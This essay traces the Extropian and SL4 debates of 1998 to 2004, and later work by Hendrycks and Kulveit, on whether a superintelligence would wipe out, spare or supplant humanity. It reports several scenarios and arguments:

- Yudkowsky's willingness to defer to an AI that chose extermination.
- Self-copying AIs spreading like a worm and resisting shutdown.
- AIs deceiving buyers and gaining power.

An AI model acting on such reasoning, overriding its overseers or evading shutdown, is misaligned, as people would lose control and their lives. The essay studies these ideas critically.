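Yudkowsky admitted that he had once said superintelligences would be ethical without realising that the ultimate good "could mean rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms". He now thought that humanity's fate depended on three questions: (1) whether superintelligences need to use matter efficiently, (2) whether they consider humans valuable, and (3) if they do, whether they would upgrade people by force. He wrote, "If (1) but not (2), we're dead." If superintelligences needed the matter and valued people, humans would either become superintelligent or stay human for ever, whichever was more efficient. If they valued people and did not upgrade them by force, humans would live in a simulated world until they were ready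 to grow up. If they neither needed the matter nor valued people, they would probably still give humans all the computing capacity they wanted, on the theory that this encourages Singularities, or else leave them alone. He said he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and that the arguments changed every month.

The fatal case resembles the indifference argument, except that Yudkowsky's machine gives people no moral weight because it has correctly discovered that they have none. It doesn't depend on malice or market forces.

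On 4 December 1998 he told Hughes that he had never proposed to exterminate humanity personally, but was willing to accept that "extermination may be the ethically correct thing to do". He would leave the decision to superintelligence, even if he knew that everyone would die as a result. He compared the question to whether a time traveller should stop the Cro-Magnons from exterminating the Neanderthals, which he could not decide. Assuming that meaning and reality exist, he gave a 98% probability that the Singularity was good and a 40% probability that human awareness was.

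Hughes replied by asking whether Yudkowsky would let the Borg absorb him if they arrived that day. The Borg, from *Star Trek*, are a collective that assimilates other species in pursuit of what it calls perfection, and Hughes considered them closer to a Singularity than humanity was. He added that an atomic bomb is more powerful than a firecracker but not necessarily a good thing.

### Yudkowsky and Bostrom, 4 to 7 December 1998

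Bostrom, then in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics, joined the discussion on 4 December, disputing the claim that nobody knows what the objective morality is. He accepted that people lack certainty about morality but thought they knew some of it. Probably everyone on the list, he argued, knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. He suggested that another simple truth might be that people now alive should get the chance to survive the Singularity. If postponing it by one year would greatly improve that chance, he felt pretty sure that waiting would be right. He did not think this view was undermined by the fact that evolution had given people the wish to survive. "Good" is a word in a human language, he reasoned, so it would not be surprising if its meaning had something to do with human concerns.

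Yudkowsky did not fully accept the example. He put the probability that such torture is "not right" at 90% or more, and said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He mainly answered that designers could leave the question to the superintelligences. If it really is right to save the people now alive, he argued, the superintelligences will see that and do it, and if they don't, the human reasoning was mistaken, so he saw nothing to gain by building in a human guess. He allowed that if superintelligences are not bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", but he knew no way to find out except by trying.

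Bostrom's next message, which survives in the passages Yudkowsky quoted, was about that exception. Some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and Bostrom did not see why this should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind might be able to recognise good and bad, but that whether it is motivated to act accordingly is a different question (he later made this distinction part of a general account of fundamental values). He concluded that designers should build in strong moral drives and connect them to a moral system that places a great value on human survival.

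On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer", partly for practical reasons. If programmers defined "human" too rigidly, people might live for an unimaginable number of years, forbidden to upload themselves or even to relieve their boredom. He argued that errors in the original values would either cancel out as the AI improved itself, and it would reach the correct morality anyway, or build up until they produced a hell. He gave a 1% chance that such constraints could produce a paradise when the alternative was extermination. He wanted programmers to make the AI seek "*correct* answers, not a particular set of answers".

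The other part was moral. Bostrom had written that, whether or not it was moral, people would want to make sure that superintelligences were kind to them and let them upload. Yudkowsky replied that doing so would be as immoral as torturing children to death, and more certainly evil.

That is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody knows what morality requires. If he couldn't be certain that torture is wrong, he had no basis for being more certain about a guarantee of kindness. Perhaps he meant that it is wrong to keep a mind from the truth. But a machine that has to be kind to humans can still discover anything, and the guarantee only prevents it from acting on one possible discovery.

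His practical objection was stronger, and Bostrom had only a partial answer. Asked what would happen if the designers got the values wrong, Bostrom (1998) conceded on 7 December that humanity might be finished. He thought designers could reduce the risk with safeguards, such as a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the other rules democratically. He also thought designers would not have to spell out every application, since a superintelligence could work out what people meant by words like "good" and "right", but he did not rely on its intelligence to make it care about morality.

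Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, though people might get run over trying to slow it down. Bostrom proposed climbing aboard before it picked up speed and taking the driver's seat.

Bostrom thought they would have to agree to disagree about whether a guarantee would be immoral. He argued that even if favouring human survival were slightly immoral, people should do it "simply because we want to survive", and nobody could ask them to engineer their own martyrdom in cold blood. A few humans who refused to upload might waste resources, but the universe had enough for them. He also recommended sparing them as a "moral insurance policy", because if a selfish superintelligence destroyed humanity and human life then turned out to have great value, the result would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did.

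The insurance argument is effective because it holds under Yudkowsky's own assumptions. He had given a 40% chance that human awareness is a good thing, and keeping some humans alive would use a tiny share of the universe. Bostrom's point about resources is less useful as a forecast, because a machine that places no value on people has no reason to give up even the few resources needed to spare them. Its designers would first have to make it generous, as Bostrom wanted.

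### No objective morality, or one that does not motivate

The argument's first premise is that there are moral facts for a superintelligence to find, so the argument fails if there is no objective morality. A machine that wanted the valley could still say that its use of the land was more valuable, but this would only mean that the machine valued it more, and the villagers would have no reason to defer to it. Yudkowsky came close to conceding this when he wrote to Hughes that, if there are no real answers, "then mine are as good as anyone's", since the villagers' answers would then be as good as his.

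If morality is objective but does not motivate, a superintelligence would not necessarily act on the moral truths it finds. It could fully understand why it is wrong to flood an inhabited valley and flood it anyway. The villagers' deaths would then be no evidence that they ought to have died, and people who had left the decision to the machine because of its knowledge would also have needed a reason to trust its motives.

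In philosophy, internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right must be at least somewhat motivated to do it, and externalism denies this. Yudkowsky used "Externalism" to mean that morality is external to human opinion, which is a separate claim. On motivation, he took the internalist side and Bostrom took the externalist side.

Yudkowsky sometimes defined morality so that a superintelligence could not fail to be moral. On 11 January 1999 he wrote that by "objective morality" he meant an unknown physical object that roughly corresponds to human goals and "motivates superintelligences". The next day he suggested defining it as "the set of choices made by an SI [superintelligence]". Nothing may fit these definitions, because two superintelligences with different designers might make different choices, and then there would be no single set. Yudkowsky expected them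 all to agree, or at least to rule out some choices as wrong. Under the second definition, anything a superintelligence does is also right, even if it kills everyone because of a programming error.

### "Singularity: Just Say No!"

That January Chris Wolcomb started a thread called "Singularity: Just Say No!" His opening post survives in part because Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist, quoted it at length. Wolcomb saw the Singularity as a direct assault on his freedom and proposed an "Anti-Singularity Party" to prevent it. He expected people to object that this would take away their freedom to build seed AIs, and replied that they would be forcing him to either be absorbed by a machine or die out, so he would "fight tyranny with tyranny". In a later passage, which Billy Brown quoted, he complained that the keener believers seemed proud of making everything human irrelevant, and that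 people were as likely to be "erased" as enhanced.

Wolcomb did not dispute that a superintelligence might know better, but he objected to having someone else decide for him, much as Bostrom had refused to vote for martyrdom. Sandberg partly agreed, but he thought it was against Extropian principles to start using force to stop others from using it. He also thought the list treated a gradual process, something like the industrial revolution, as a single irresistible thing. Believers could then dismiss any counterargument by saying that the machines would be too clever to predict.

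Another subscriber, whose name is missing from the archived copy, defended the Singularity with an analogy from evolution. Reptilian minds might have dreaded being dominated by a mammalian cortex, yet humans, who have both, find that the added layers give them a fuller experience. This is a good reason to welcome improvements to one's own mind but not to welcome replacement, because the reptilian part survives in the analogy, and a person would not survive being taken apart for atoms by a machine.

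Brown thought that people could do little to protect themselves except make sure their seed AIs were sane. J. R. Molloy replied that a sane AI would be more of a threat than an insane one, because human cultures are insane and it would be extremely at odds with them. Yudkowsky answered on 26 January that if things were really that bad, "I'm going to side with the AIs." He still preferred a sane AI for humanity's sake, because an insane one might be randomly destructive and would have nothing in common with people, who had got at least a few things right. Molloy and Yudkowsky both took sanity to mean correct reasoning, which they thought might lead a machine to turn against humanity.

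### The argument for haste

On 19 January Wolcomb quoted a more practical reply from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought it would be ironic if Wolcomb delayed the seed AI and goo smothered him, when the Singularity would have given him more pleasure than he could imagine. "Goo" was the list's word for runaway nanomachines that turn everything into copies of themselves. Wolcomb answered that people must take full responsibility for how they made seed AIs. As for goo, he wanted as many people as possible to have nanotechnology, so that harmless groups would outnumber malign ones.

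Yudkowsky thought numbers would not help. He had told Hughes in December that technical progress reduces the resources needed to destroy the world, until one person with nanotechnology can do it. A small group could not safely keep the technology to itself, because it would need so many researchers that one of them would cheat. Delay would remove none of these dangers and would leave more time for a war with existing weapons.

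This was why he was in a hurry. He told Bostrom that he did not morally care when the Singularity happened, as long as it was within the next thousand years or so, but that the longer it took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first. He gave dates in a March 1999 thread called "Yudkowsky's AI (again)", and they survive in a reply by a subscriber who posted as den Otter. A "Power" here is a superintelligence, whether it began as a program or an upgraded human.

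| Event | Earliest or most optimistic date | Most realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| War with nanotechnology | 2003 | Before 2015 |
| Seed AI becomes a Power | 2006 | 2020 |
| A human becomes a Power | 2025 | 2040 |

In both columns the war comes first and the human upgraded into a Power comes last. Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of "making it", probably less. He thought an AI project might finish before the war if people hurried. An upgraded human would almost certainly come too late, because turning a person into a Power would take far more advanced nanotechnology than destroying the world would.

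Yudkowsky was much less confident about what an AI Power would do with people. In March 1999 he called it a "fifty-fifty coinflip" and said he just didn't know. Three months earlier, he had been 98% sure that the Singularity was good. If he held both estimates at once, nearly half of the futures he expected were good ones in which humans fared badly. In 2004 he wrote that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence of SIs", though his 1999 estimate gave humans only even odds.

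He nevertheless thought this even chance was ten times larger than the chance of all the other happy outcomes put together. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a hurried AI project has a 40% chance of finishing before the war and a 50% chance of producing a machine that treats people well. The chance of a good outcome is then 20%. Suppose also that the world has only a 4% chance of lasting until 2040 without a war or an AI. With the same 50% chance of good treatment, waiting for a human Power gives 2%. Even if the human Power were certain to be kind, waiting would give only 4%, so hurrying would be better unless the AI had less than a 10% chance of being kind. Yudkowsky could therefore recommend speed without being at all confident that an AI would be kind.

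The calculation can instead favor delay if designers use the extra time to make the AI safer. Suppose a delay reduces the chance of finishing before the war from 40% to 30%, but raises the chance of good treatment from 50% to 80%. The chance of a good outcome then rises from 20% to 24%. Bostrom had suggested this kind of trade with his one-year postponement.

Yudkowsky ruled it out because he thought designers had almost no influence over what a superintelligence would ultimately want. In the March thread he told Lee Daniel Crocker that with enough superintelligence they would both arrive at the same truth "no matter what ideas we started out with". If that belief is dropped, designers might be able to improve the odds of the coinflip. His practical argument therefore depended on his moral one, although he described the moral one as a supplement.

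*The Plan to Singularity*, his outline of how to build a seed AI, accordingly sets a target date of 2010, preferably 2005. He chose the date as a probable deadline for building AI before more destructive technologies arrived, not as a forecast, and he allowed that AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly. In January 2000 he still argued that AI could run on IBM's Blue Gene, a supercomputer then in development, but that uploading would come only after nanotechnological weapons.

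No nanotechnological war had happened by the end of 2015. His 1999 estimate could still have been reasonable, since likely events sometimes fail to happen. But in these posts he supported it with little beyond the general point that destruction keeps getting easier, and most of the case for haste depended on that estimate.

### Den Otter's reply

Den Otter answered that Yudkowsky was wrong to fear nanotechnological war more than a Power. Such a war would involve fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, while a Power would be like a god among monkeys. He considered any Power other than oneself an unacceptable threat, because humans could not predict it and would be completely at its mercy. A rational person should therefore accept almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself, and should leave Earth in the meantime, perhaps for Mars.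 Den Otter didn't care whether morality was objective, and would ignore it if it required him to die.

Yudkowsky replied that if everyone reasoned like this, only one human could become a Power, and everyone would sabotage everyone else. He put den Otter's chance of winning at one in six billion to start with, and at most one in a hundred. He argued that a Power might be kind, but goo would certainly not spare anyone. Den Otter therefore had a better chance of getting whatever he wanted if he helped to "create an AI Power as fast as possible".

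Den Otter described a way out of the sabotage problem the same day to another subscriber, Michael Lorrey. A small group could pool its money and knowledge, and all its members could become Powers at the same moment. He admitted that he had no idea what would happen next. The plan breaks his own rule, since each member would face several Powers other than himself. He also warned that even the most benevolent person could turn into a genocidal Power, because the change might transform that person's ethics unpredictably. If so, den Otter could not count on the Power he became to preserve anything he cared about.

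Lorrey preferred to choose the first uploads for their integrity and have them take something like an oath of office. Yudkowsky doubted that an oath would hold. He argued that humans evolved a sense of honour because they make mistakes and can hurt one another, and he did not expect such feelings to direct a Power. He himself had resolved never to wipe out humanity for its resources under any conditions, because a fallible mind that allowed itself exceptions might act on one by mistake. A superintelligence would not be fallible in that way, so it would no longer have that reason to keep the rule, and he expected a superintelligent version of himself to decide differently "given a certain set of facts".

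### Riley's question

On 12 December 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that the goal was to create AIs so much smarter than humans in every field, including philosophy, that they would be better judges than we are. Kathryn Riley asked how anyone would then know when the AI was mistaken. She also asked Yudkowsky whether he would fight the AI or willingly lay down his life if it decided, out of wisdom or because of a flaw, that the human race should not exist.

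Yudkowsky said he would lay down his life, "as if it mattered", since no human could effectively resist a Power. Even if he resisted and won, he argued, his own mind would grow over trillions of subjective years until it was superintelligent too. He would then see that the Power had been right, restore it and kill himself, having only wasted time and computing power.

This assumes that his enlarged mind would agree with the machine he had defeated. If the machine had a flaw, as Riley suggested it might, the two could disagree, and he would have been right to fight. Yudkowsky excluded the flaw by definition, as de Garis had excluded obedient machines. He said a mind with the typical defects of a computer program would be "too dumb to be a Power". But people facing a machine that had decided to kill them would not know whether it met his definition. Riley had asked how they could tell, and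 he did not answer that part of her question.

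## Competition: selection among AIs that copy themselves

In September 2000, in an Extropians thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?", Eugene Leitl argued that AIs would copy themselves, that the copies would compete for computers, and that the winners would have no use for people. He thought people could die without any machine judging humanity, whereas Riley and Yudkowsky both pictured one machine that makes such a judgment. If he is right, starting with a kind machine gives little protection, because competition can replace it with less kind descendants.

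### Leitl's argument

Leitl began with how people would build such an AI, writing on 6 September that a superintelligence would not come from explicit human programming and that the only visible route was to steal from biology. Programmers could simulate a brain's development on a computer, or breed programs by making many variants, keeping those that do best on a test, and varying those again. A programmer who breeds an AI chooses the test but doesn't write the resulting program, and may not know what motives it has.

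Leitl thought power and safety conflicted. He told J. R. Molloy that a robot able to protect its owner from a superhuman enemy would have to be as flexible as the enemy, and would also have to be unpredictable, because the enemy would exploit any predictability.

In the posts of 26 to 28 September, the first AI to enter a loop of self-improvement wipes out all its rivals, and "only then it radiates", as Leitl put it. In biology, a species radiates when it branches into many. The AI spreads altered copies of itself across the network like a computer worm. Copying is much faster than building new computers, so Leitl expected "instant resource scarcity", after which the less fit copies would be deleted.

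Some invented numbers show how quickly this could happen. A program that doubles its numbers every minute fills a million computers in twenty minutes, while building another million computers takes months. Once those computers are full, a new copy can run only by displacing an old one. Suppose no copy dislikes people, but one in a million has a slight tendency to take over computers that people are using, which lets its line grow 1 per cent faster per generation than the others. After about 1,400 generations, its descendants are as numerous as all the rest together. If a generation lasts an hour, that takes two months.

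Leitl gave two reasons why the survivors would not spare humanity. The first was that the gap between them and us was probably larger than the gap between humans and viruses. Researchers who study the tobacco mosaic virus don't think about its interests, he wrote, and nobody feels sentimental about cyanobacteria for being our ancestors. The second reason, precaution, survives in a passage that Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, quoted on 28 September. Leitl expected AIs loose on the network to improve quickly, partly by competing with one another and partly because people would be trying to shut them down. Before long they would probably kill everyone "just to be on the safe side", and he said he would do the same in their place.

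That last step describes a calculating enemy and involves little selection, but selection can produce a similar result without calculation. People who try to shut down AIs will succeed first with the easiest targets, and the copies that remain will be the ones that hide or resist.

### Molloy and Atkins

Molloy thought Leitl was projecting his own callousness onto the machines. On 26 September Molloy cited the Indian spiritual teacher Jiddu Krishnamurti for the view that fully mature intelligence always includes compassion. He also suggested that people could breed each new generation from the friendliest AIs. Leitl answered that the only AI that counts is the one that enters the self-improvement loop, and asked why that one should stay friendly.

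When Leitl described the mutated copies, Molloy asked, "Now who's anthropomorphizing?" He thought AIs might well avoid sex because it clouds reasoning. According to Molloy's next message, Leitl replied that he had been thinking of bacteria in a Petri dish. Bacteria compete without thoughts or feelings, so the charge does not apply to the copying argument, though it has some force against Leitl's remark about what he would do in the AIs' place. Molloy then accepted that AIs would compete, but expected them to be very friendly to their sexual partners.

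His proposal to breed for friendliness was much better than these replies. It works as long as people control which AIs reproduce, but Leitl objected that they would lose that control.

Atkins was less confident than Molloy. She hoped for compassion between species, but when she listed reasons an AI might value us, she answered them with "Go tell it to the chimps." Two days later she asked why AIs would bother to kill everyone. She argued that once AIs could program themselves, people could not destroy the AIs without destroying humanity too, and the AIs would still need human knowledge of how to run a society in the real world.

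She also thought AIs could copy themselves as exactly as they liked. Partway through that message, Atkins conceded that if programs multiply faster than anyone can gather matter and energy, they will compete for whatever is available. She asked, "Is there any hope for a more cooperative pattern?" and whether groups cooperate only to compete with other groups.

Selection may well preserve cooperation among machines, as it has among ants and people. But machines that cooperate with each other can still harm humans, for example by building a dam that drowns the people living in the valley. Selection would favour kindness to humans only if the kind machines gained something by it that the others didn't.

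### One mind or many copies

Leitl wrote on 29 September that Darwinian evolution has only two premises, imperfect replication and limited resources. It makes no difference which copies survive if they are all identical, and less fit copies can survive alongside the others if resources are unlimited. He later added that selection needs a population, since a single individual has nothing to compete with.

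Yudkowsky disputed the first premise. He could find no final goal that would make it useful for an AI to branch into competing varieties, since doing so would not help it survive, be happy, be friendly, or bring about any particular state of the universe. An AI that wants something has a reason to make sure its copies want it too. He concluded that an AI would create competing varieties only if it had an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify at its own expense.

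The science fiction writer Damien Broderick pointed out that this assumes either that superintelligences never copy themselves or that they check their copies perfectly for errors. Yudkowsky replied that both seemed more plausible to him than the alternatives. He argued that even if distance forced a mind to run in several places, the parts would use identical algorithms and could settle small disagreements by compromise or a coin toss. He compared the result to a multicellular organism that cannot get cancer.

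He was right that accidental copying errors are easy to catch. A program can compute a 256-bit fingerprint of the original and compare it with the copy's. A random error has about one chance in 10^77 of leaving the fingerprint unchanged, so an AI could make a trillion copies a second for the age of the universe and not expect to miss an error.

But a mind keeps learning after it is copied, and learning changes it. Two identical copies that do different work for a year will no longer have the same fingerprint, so an AI checking its copies must tell useful learning from a change in goals. An AI that understands its own design might manage this, but one that emerged from a breeding program, as Leitl expected, might not know where in its code its goals are.

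Leitl replied on 2 October that branching is an "emergent" property, so no goal has to favour it. He could not see how anything that began under Darwinian conditions, and was still surrounded by them, could leave them for good. A mind that stays in one place has limited reach, but if it sends out a distant clone, it creates a population. He said that keeping the clones from ever changing would make them brittle. He didn't explain the word there, but identical copies share the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one works on all.

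His own scenario weakens his case. If the first self-improving AI wipes out every rival, only one AI is left when humanity's fate is decided. The outcome then depends on that AI's goals, since it could protect people if it cares about them and guards its copies, or kill them before any competition starts if it doesn't care. *Intelligence or evolution*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, identifies the same weak point. It argues that anyone who expects evolution to shape the future must show that no single AI will race ahead of the rest, and that the long trend towards cooperation, from multicellular life to firms and civilisations, has a fundamental limit.

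### How fast: the debate of September 1998

Two years earlier, the Extropians had argued about whether anything could race ahead like that, in a discussion of Vinge's Singularity that Hanson organised. *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) preserves part of it, including Hanson's attack on a passage by Yudkowsky about computer speeds, which Hanson called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth.

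Yudkowsky supposed that computers as clever as people take over the work of making computers faster. They first double their speed in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to four years, so speed would become infinite by then.

The arithmetic is correct, but Hanson doubted the premise that doubling the thought given to a problem halves the time it takes. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but computers were not improving three times as fast. He did not think anyone would expect hardware to improve twice as fast if the number of computer researchers doubled the next year. He also observed that economic growth had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of human brains, but had barely sped up in the past century while processors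 got enormously faster.

Yudkowsky answered that the passage was only an illustration and left out nanotechnology and gains in the quality of thought. When Hanson asked what his estimates were based on, if not other cases of growth, Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that he had designed the thing and this was how he thought it would work, which gave Hanson no evidence he could check. Yudkowsky believed that with a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

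If Hanson's doubts are right, a sudden takeover by one machine is less likely, but the crowd of AIs that Leitl described is more likely. If progress takes decades, many companies and governments will have AIs of similar ability, and those AIs can compete. Vinge thought a takeoff might be both fast and spread across many machines. He rated a very hard takeoff over a fine-grained network of many small processors as the most probable outcome. He rated no Singularity at all as the second most probable, because people might never learn to manage complex software.

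Finney drew a more hopeful conclusion from selection. Others on the list had argued that people could no more understand posthumans than insects can understand people. He replied that insects do predict people, at the level of detail they need. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people with nets, and lice and roaches thrive around humans. He suggested that humans might similarly predict a few simple things about posthumans, perhaps by using Hanson's reasoning from "fundamental principles of selection and evolution".

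This reasoning works only if posthumans compete, since we can infer little from selection about a mind with no rivals. Also, insects got their knowledge of large animals over countless generations in which the ones that guessed wrong died, but humans facing their first superintelligence would have no such record to learn from.

### "Eugene's nuclear threat"

Leitl knew no way to make AIs friendly. The only plan he thought might work was to avoid building AI by evolutionary methods until mature uploads existed, so that as many people as possible could move into computers before faster minds arrived. He didn't believe anyone could suppress the technology permanently, but he hoped to slow some research and speed up the rest.

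Asked how he would enforce this, Leitl wrote that he would "literally nuke individual facilities" if there were a convincing threat, and likened himself to the Peacers of Vinge's fiction, who suppress dangerous technology by force. In *Eugene's nuclear threat*, posted on 29 September, Yudkowsky (2000) quoted the remark and asked whether Leitl was so sure that he knew better than the people in the laboratory. Yudkowsky argued that voting and laws make sense when people must go on living together, but that creating the first AI was a single engineering decision, and the best available course was to trust the engineer. An hour later he clarified that he trusted the builders' intentions but was not "screamingly enthusiastic" about their competence. He saw no alternative, because he thought coercion would only make things worse.

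Leitl defended himself by arguing that if he was wrong, some researchers would be dead, but if they were wrong, everyone would be. Yudkowsky replied that if Leitl was wrong, runaway nanomachines might kill everyone after the AI that could have prevented it had been destroyed. He added that Leitl would also have committed deliberate murder, and that Leitl's rule would let anyone who distrusted uploading kill the people working on it. Under that rule, Yudkowsky wrote, "*I* would have the right to kill *you*, this instant," since Leitl might be slowing down AI.

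Leitl accepted that there would be errors. He would seek second, third and fourth opinions before acting, and would strike only at threats to the whole species. These included credible developers of goo, but not the makers of genetically modified crops. He would not rule out his policy for being unpopular, but he did not claim to know that it would work out better than a nonviolent one.

Leitl's comparison justifies far too much. Suppose a strike kills 100 researchers and six billion lives are at stake. By his reasoning, the strike is worthwhile if the laboratory has more than one chance in 60 million of killing everyone, and few laboratories doing powerful research could prove their risk was lower. Suppose the strike also has one chance in a thousand of starting a war that kills a billion people. That adds a million expected deaths and raises the threshold to about one chance in 6,000. Whether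 the strike is worthwhile depends mostly on the side effects of violence, which Yudkowsky was asking about and Leitl's comparison left out.

Atkins thought the best protection was a hopeful vision of the future that would give bright young people something better to work on. Leitl agreed, but expected a few of them to turn out pathological whatever anyone did. Calling himself "truly evil", he proposed an early screening programme to find such people and lock them up. Atkins answered that people who are not sick also make decisions with terrible consequences. Dangerous research was also hard to pick out. Leitl admitted that molecular circuitry, his own interest, would be very handy for superhuman AI as well as necessary for uploads.

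Yudkowsky proposed watching the AI before releasing it. His team would see how it handled ambiguous requests, and whether it stayed friendly through at least one unaided change in its philosophy or design. If it became clearly more altruistic than its programmers, Yudkowsky asked, "why not go for it?" In the same message he quoted Leitl as saying that the logic of the debate had led him to a position he would never have dreamed of holding. Leitl ended by saying he hoped they were both wrong.

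### Finney's five assumptions

On 2 October Hal Finney listed five assumptions one must make to believe that a laboratory breeding a self-improving AI would end the world. The process must produce an AI, the AI must meet no bottleneck as it improves itself, it must want to wipe out humans, it must succeed, and wiping out humans must be bad.

The first looked doubtful in 2000, after decades of failure, but developers have since built general-purpose AI. They mostly trained large neural networks on human writing, using an algorithm that adjusts the network step by step to reduce its errors. Leitl was right that nobody would program such a system line by line, but wrong that its builders would have to breed it or copy the development of a brain. An AI therefore need not start out as a product of Darwinian selection.

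On the second, Finney suggested that a brain's complexity might grow faster than its intelligence, so that improving itself would get harder as it got smarter. Molloy said this made no sense, because a smarter brain is better at seeing how to improve itself. Both effects can be real, and the outcome depends on which is larger. Suppose each redesign makes an AI 10 per cent better at redesigning. If each redesign is also 5 per cent harder than the last, every step is shorter than the one before, and even an endless series of steps would take only 22 times as long as the first. If each is 20 per cent harder, every step takes about 9 per cent longer than the one before. Neither man had figures for this. Leitl's argument can hold despite a bottleneck, because programs that can't improve themselves any further can still copy themselves and compete.

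Finney thought it was a leap to assume that an evolved AI would want to kill everyone. It might be friendly, or it might find people useful, as the hidden superintelligences do in Greg Bear's novel *Moving Mars*. But the argument for catastrophe doesn't need an assumption that strong. As Yudkowsky had argued on the list in early September, an AI can destroy people without wanting to, and for selection to have this effect, it is enough that the copies that take people's resources outnumber the ones that don't. Usefulness is a better defence, but only until machines can do the same work more cheaply.

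The fourth assumption deserved more attention than it got. Finney noted that an AI would have physical handicaps and that "Super-intelligence is not omnipotence." Molloy agreed, adding that Stephen Hawking was only as menacing as his electric wheelchair could make him. An AI that killed everyone while it still needed people to run the power stations and chip factories would soon stop working. Leitl supposed that the AIs would have developed their own hardware by then, but that is a large industrial project, and he did not say how they would complete it unnoticed. His varied population of AIs would be harder to stop than a single AI in one respect, because people would have to find every copy to prevent a survivor from starting again.

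Finney raised the fifth almost as an afterthought. He distinguished mindless goo from "an expanding, curious, exploratory new super-intelligent life form", and thought that replacement by the latter "may not be entirely evil". Atkins replied that humans are already an expanding, curious and exploratory life form, and asked by what standard of good it could be right to destroy humanity when it could be transformed instead. Leitl's argument offers a further reply to Finney. Competition favours whatever copies itself best, and curiosity or consciousness would survive only if it helped with that, so someone willing to be replaced by a better mind could not be sure of getting one.

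Finney wanted to show that Leitl was too sure of himself, and the list does that. If each assumption has an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 3 per cent. But a 3 per cent chance of six billion deaths is still nearly 200 million expected deaths, so doubt alone does not refute Leitl's reasoning. A better objection is that a strike is justified only if it also lowers the risk. Destroying one laboratory leaves the others, which would then have a reason to work in secret.

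### Does selection apply to superintelligence at all?

The dispute resumed on SL4, in the thread "Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence". On 4 January 2004 Perry Metzger wrote that escaping selection would be like getting rid of gravity, as long as competitors with heritable traits share limited resources. Yudkowsky had replied that selection requires more than limited resources, and had listed further conditions that must all hold. Metzger answered them one by one.

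| Yudkowsky's condition | Metzger's answer |
|---|---|
| Frequent death frees up resources | Some single-celled organisms have no real limit on their lifespan and still evolve, and death will stay frequent anyway |
| Several types with heritable traits compete | Any change at all creates them |
| The traits vary substantially | Variation arises with time, and different experiences may be enough |
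| Reproductive success varies substantially | Slight advantages build up like compound interest |
| The traits correlate with success | This matters less when entities design their descendants |
| The process runs for many generations | Breeders have transformed animals in six to twelve generations |

A formula that breeders use, R = h² × S, shows why the conditions work together. R is the change in a trait's average over one generation, S is how far the average of the individuals that reproduce differs from the average of the whole population, and h² is the share of that difference that their offspring inherit. If all the AIs are equally willing to take people's land, S is zero and selection doesn't change that willingness. Metzger was right that a small R, repeated often enough, adds up to a large change. But Yudkowsky also argued that selection uses up variation, and without a fresh supply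 the change stops. Metzger replied that he saw billions of species, but living things have a constant supply of mutations, which a careful superintelligence might not have.

Metzger's fifth answer supports Yudkowsky's argument more than his own. If entities design their descendants, the descendants will have whatever traits the designers want, and the designers need not want them to be good at reproducing. His sixth answer has a similar problem, because his example was Russian experiments in domesticating wild animals, in which people chose the parents.

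He was more persuasive about institutions. He wrote that companies, societies and investment strategies evolve without genes, and that competition will still limit what intelligent designers can do. A company may design its products with great foresight and still go bankrupt because a rival's products are cheaper. The organism without cancer in Yudkowsky's example has no such rival, so his argument holds only if one mind, or a group that acts as one, is in control.

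Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, described futures in which unguided evolution continues to produce complex, intelligent organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. He argued that, under certain conditions, the only way to prevent this would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits succeed.

SL4 members discussed the essay that autumn. Sebastian Hagen suggested that two civilisations would hardly ever reach superintelligence at the same time, so the first could tolerate some inefficiency. Michael Wilson replied that the dangerous competition would be within one civilisation. He thought minds without subjective experience would reason more efficiently than minds like ours, and that unrestrained competition "ultimately fills the universe with selfish replicators". He saw this as a reason for what Bostrom called a singleton, a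 single power able to prevent such competition. Somebody would still have to give that power the right goals, which is the same problem as with the first AI.

### The argument returns

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks revived the selection argument in 2023. In his version, the AIs compete as products, which companies and armies choose because they do more for less money. He expected this pressure to favour AIs that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power, and he held that selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards other species. Unlike Leitl's argument, his doesn't require an AI to escape onto the network, only buyers who must keep up with their rivals.

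The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered him in *The Selfish Machine*. They used a framework by Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. The more an intelligent agent directs the process, the less Darwinian it is. They compared AI development to domestication, in which breeders decide which animals reproduce. A plain-language version of *The Selfish Machine* warns that people, as products of brutal competition, are tempted to project their own "Darwinian demons" onto machines. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) made the same critique for general readers.

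The comparison with domestication strengthens Molloy's breeding proposal. Customers prefer obedient software to software that schemes against them, just as farmers prefer docile cattle. But a breeder can select only for traits he can observe. If buyers can't distinguish an honest AI from one that deceives them skilfully, their choices will favour both. Breeders also compete with each other, and a company that restricts its AI tightly may lose business to one that doesn't.

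Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed this second worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argued that economies, cultures and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people's labour and participation. As AI replaces these, the institutions have less reason to serve people, and those that still do so when it puts them at a disadvantage lose out to competitors. This can happen without any AI secretly copying itself or planning a takeover. Domestication is a poor answer to this version because it assumes that the breeders stay in charge, and the succession argument gives reasons to think they may not.

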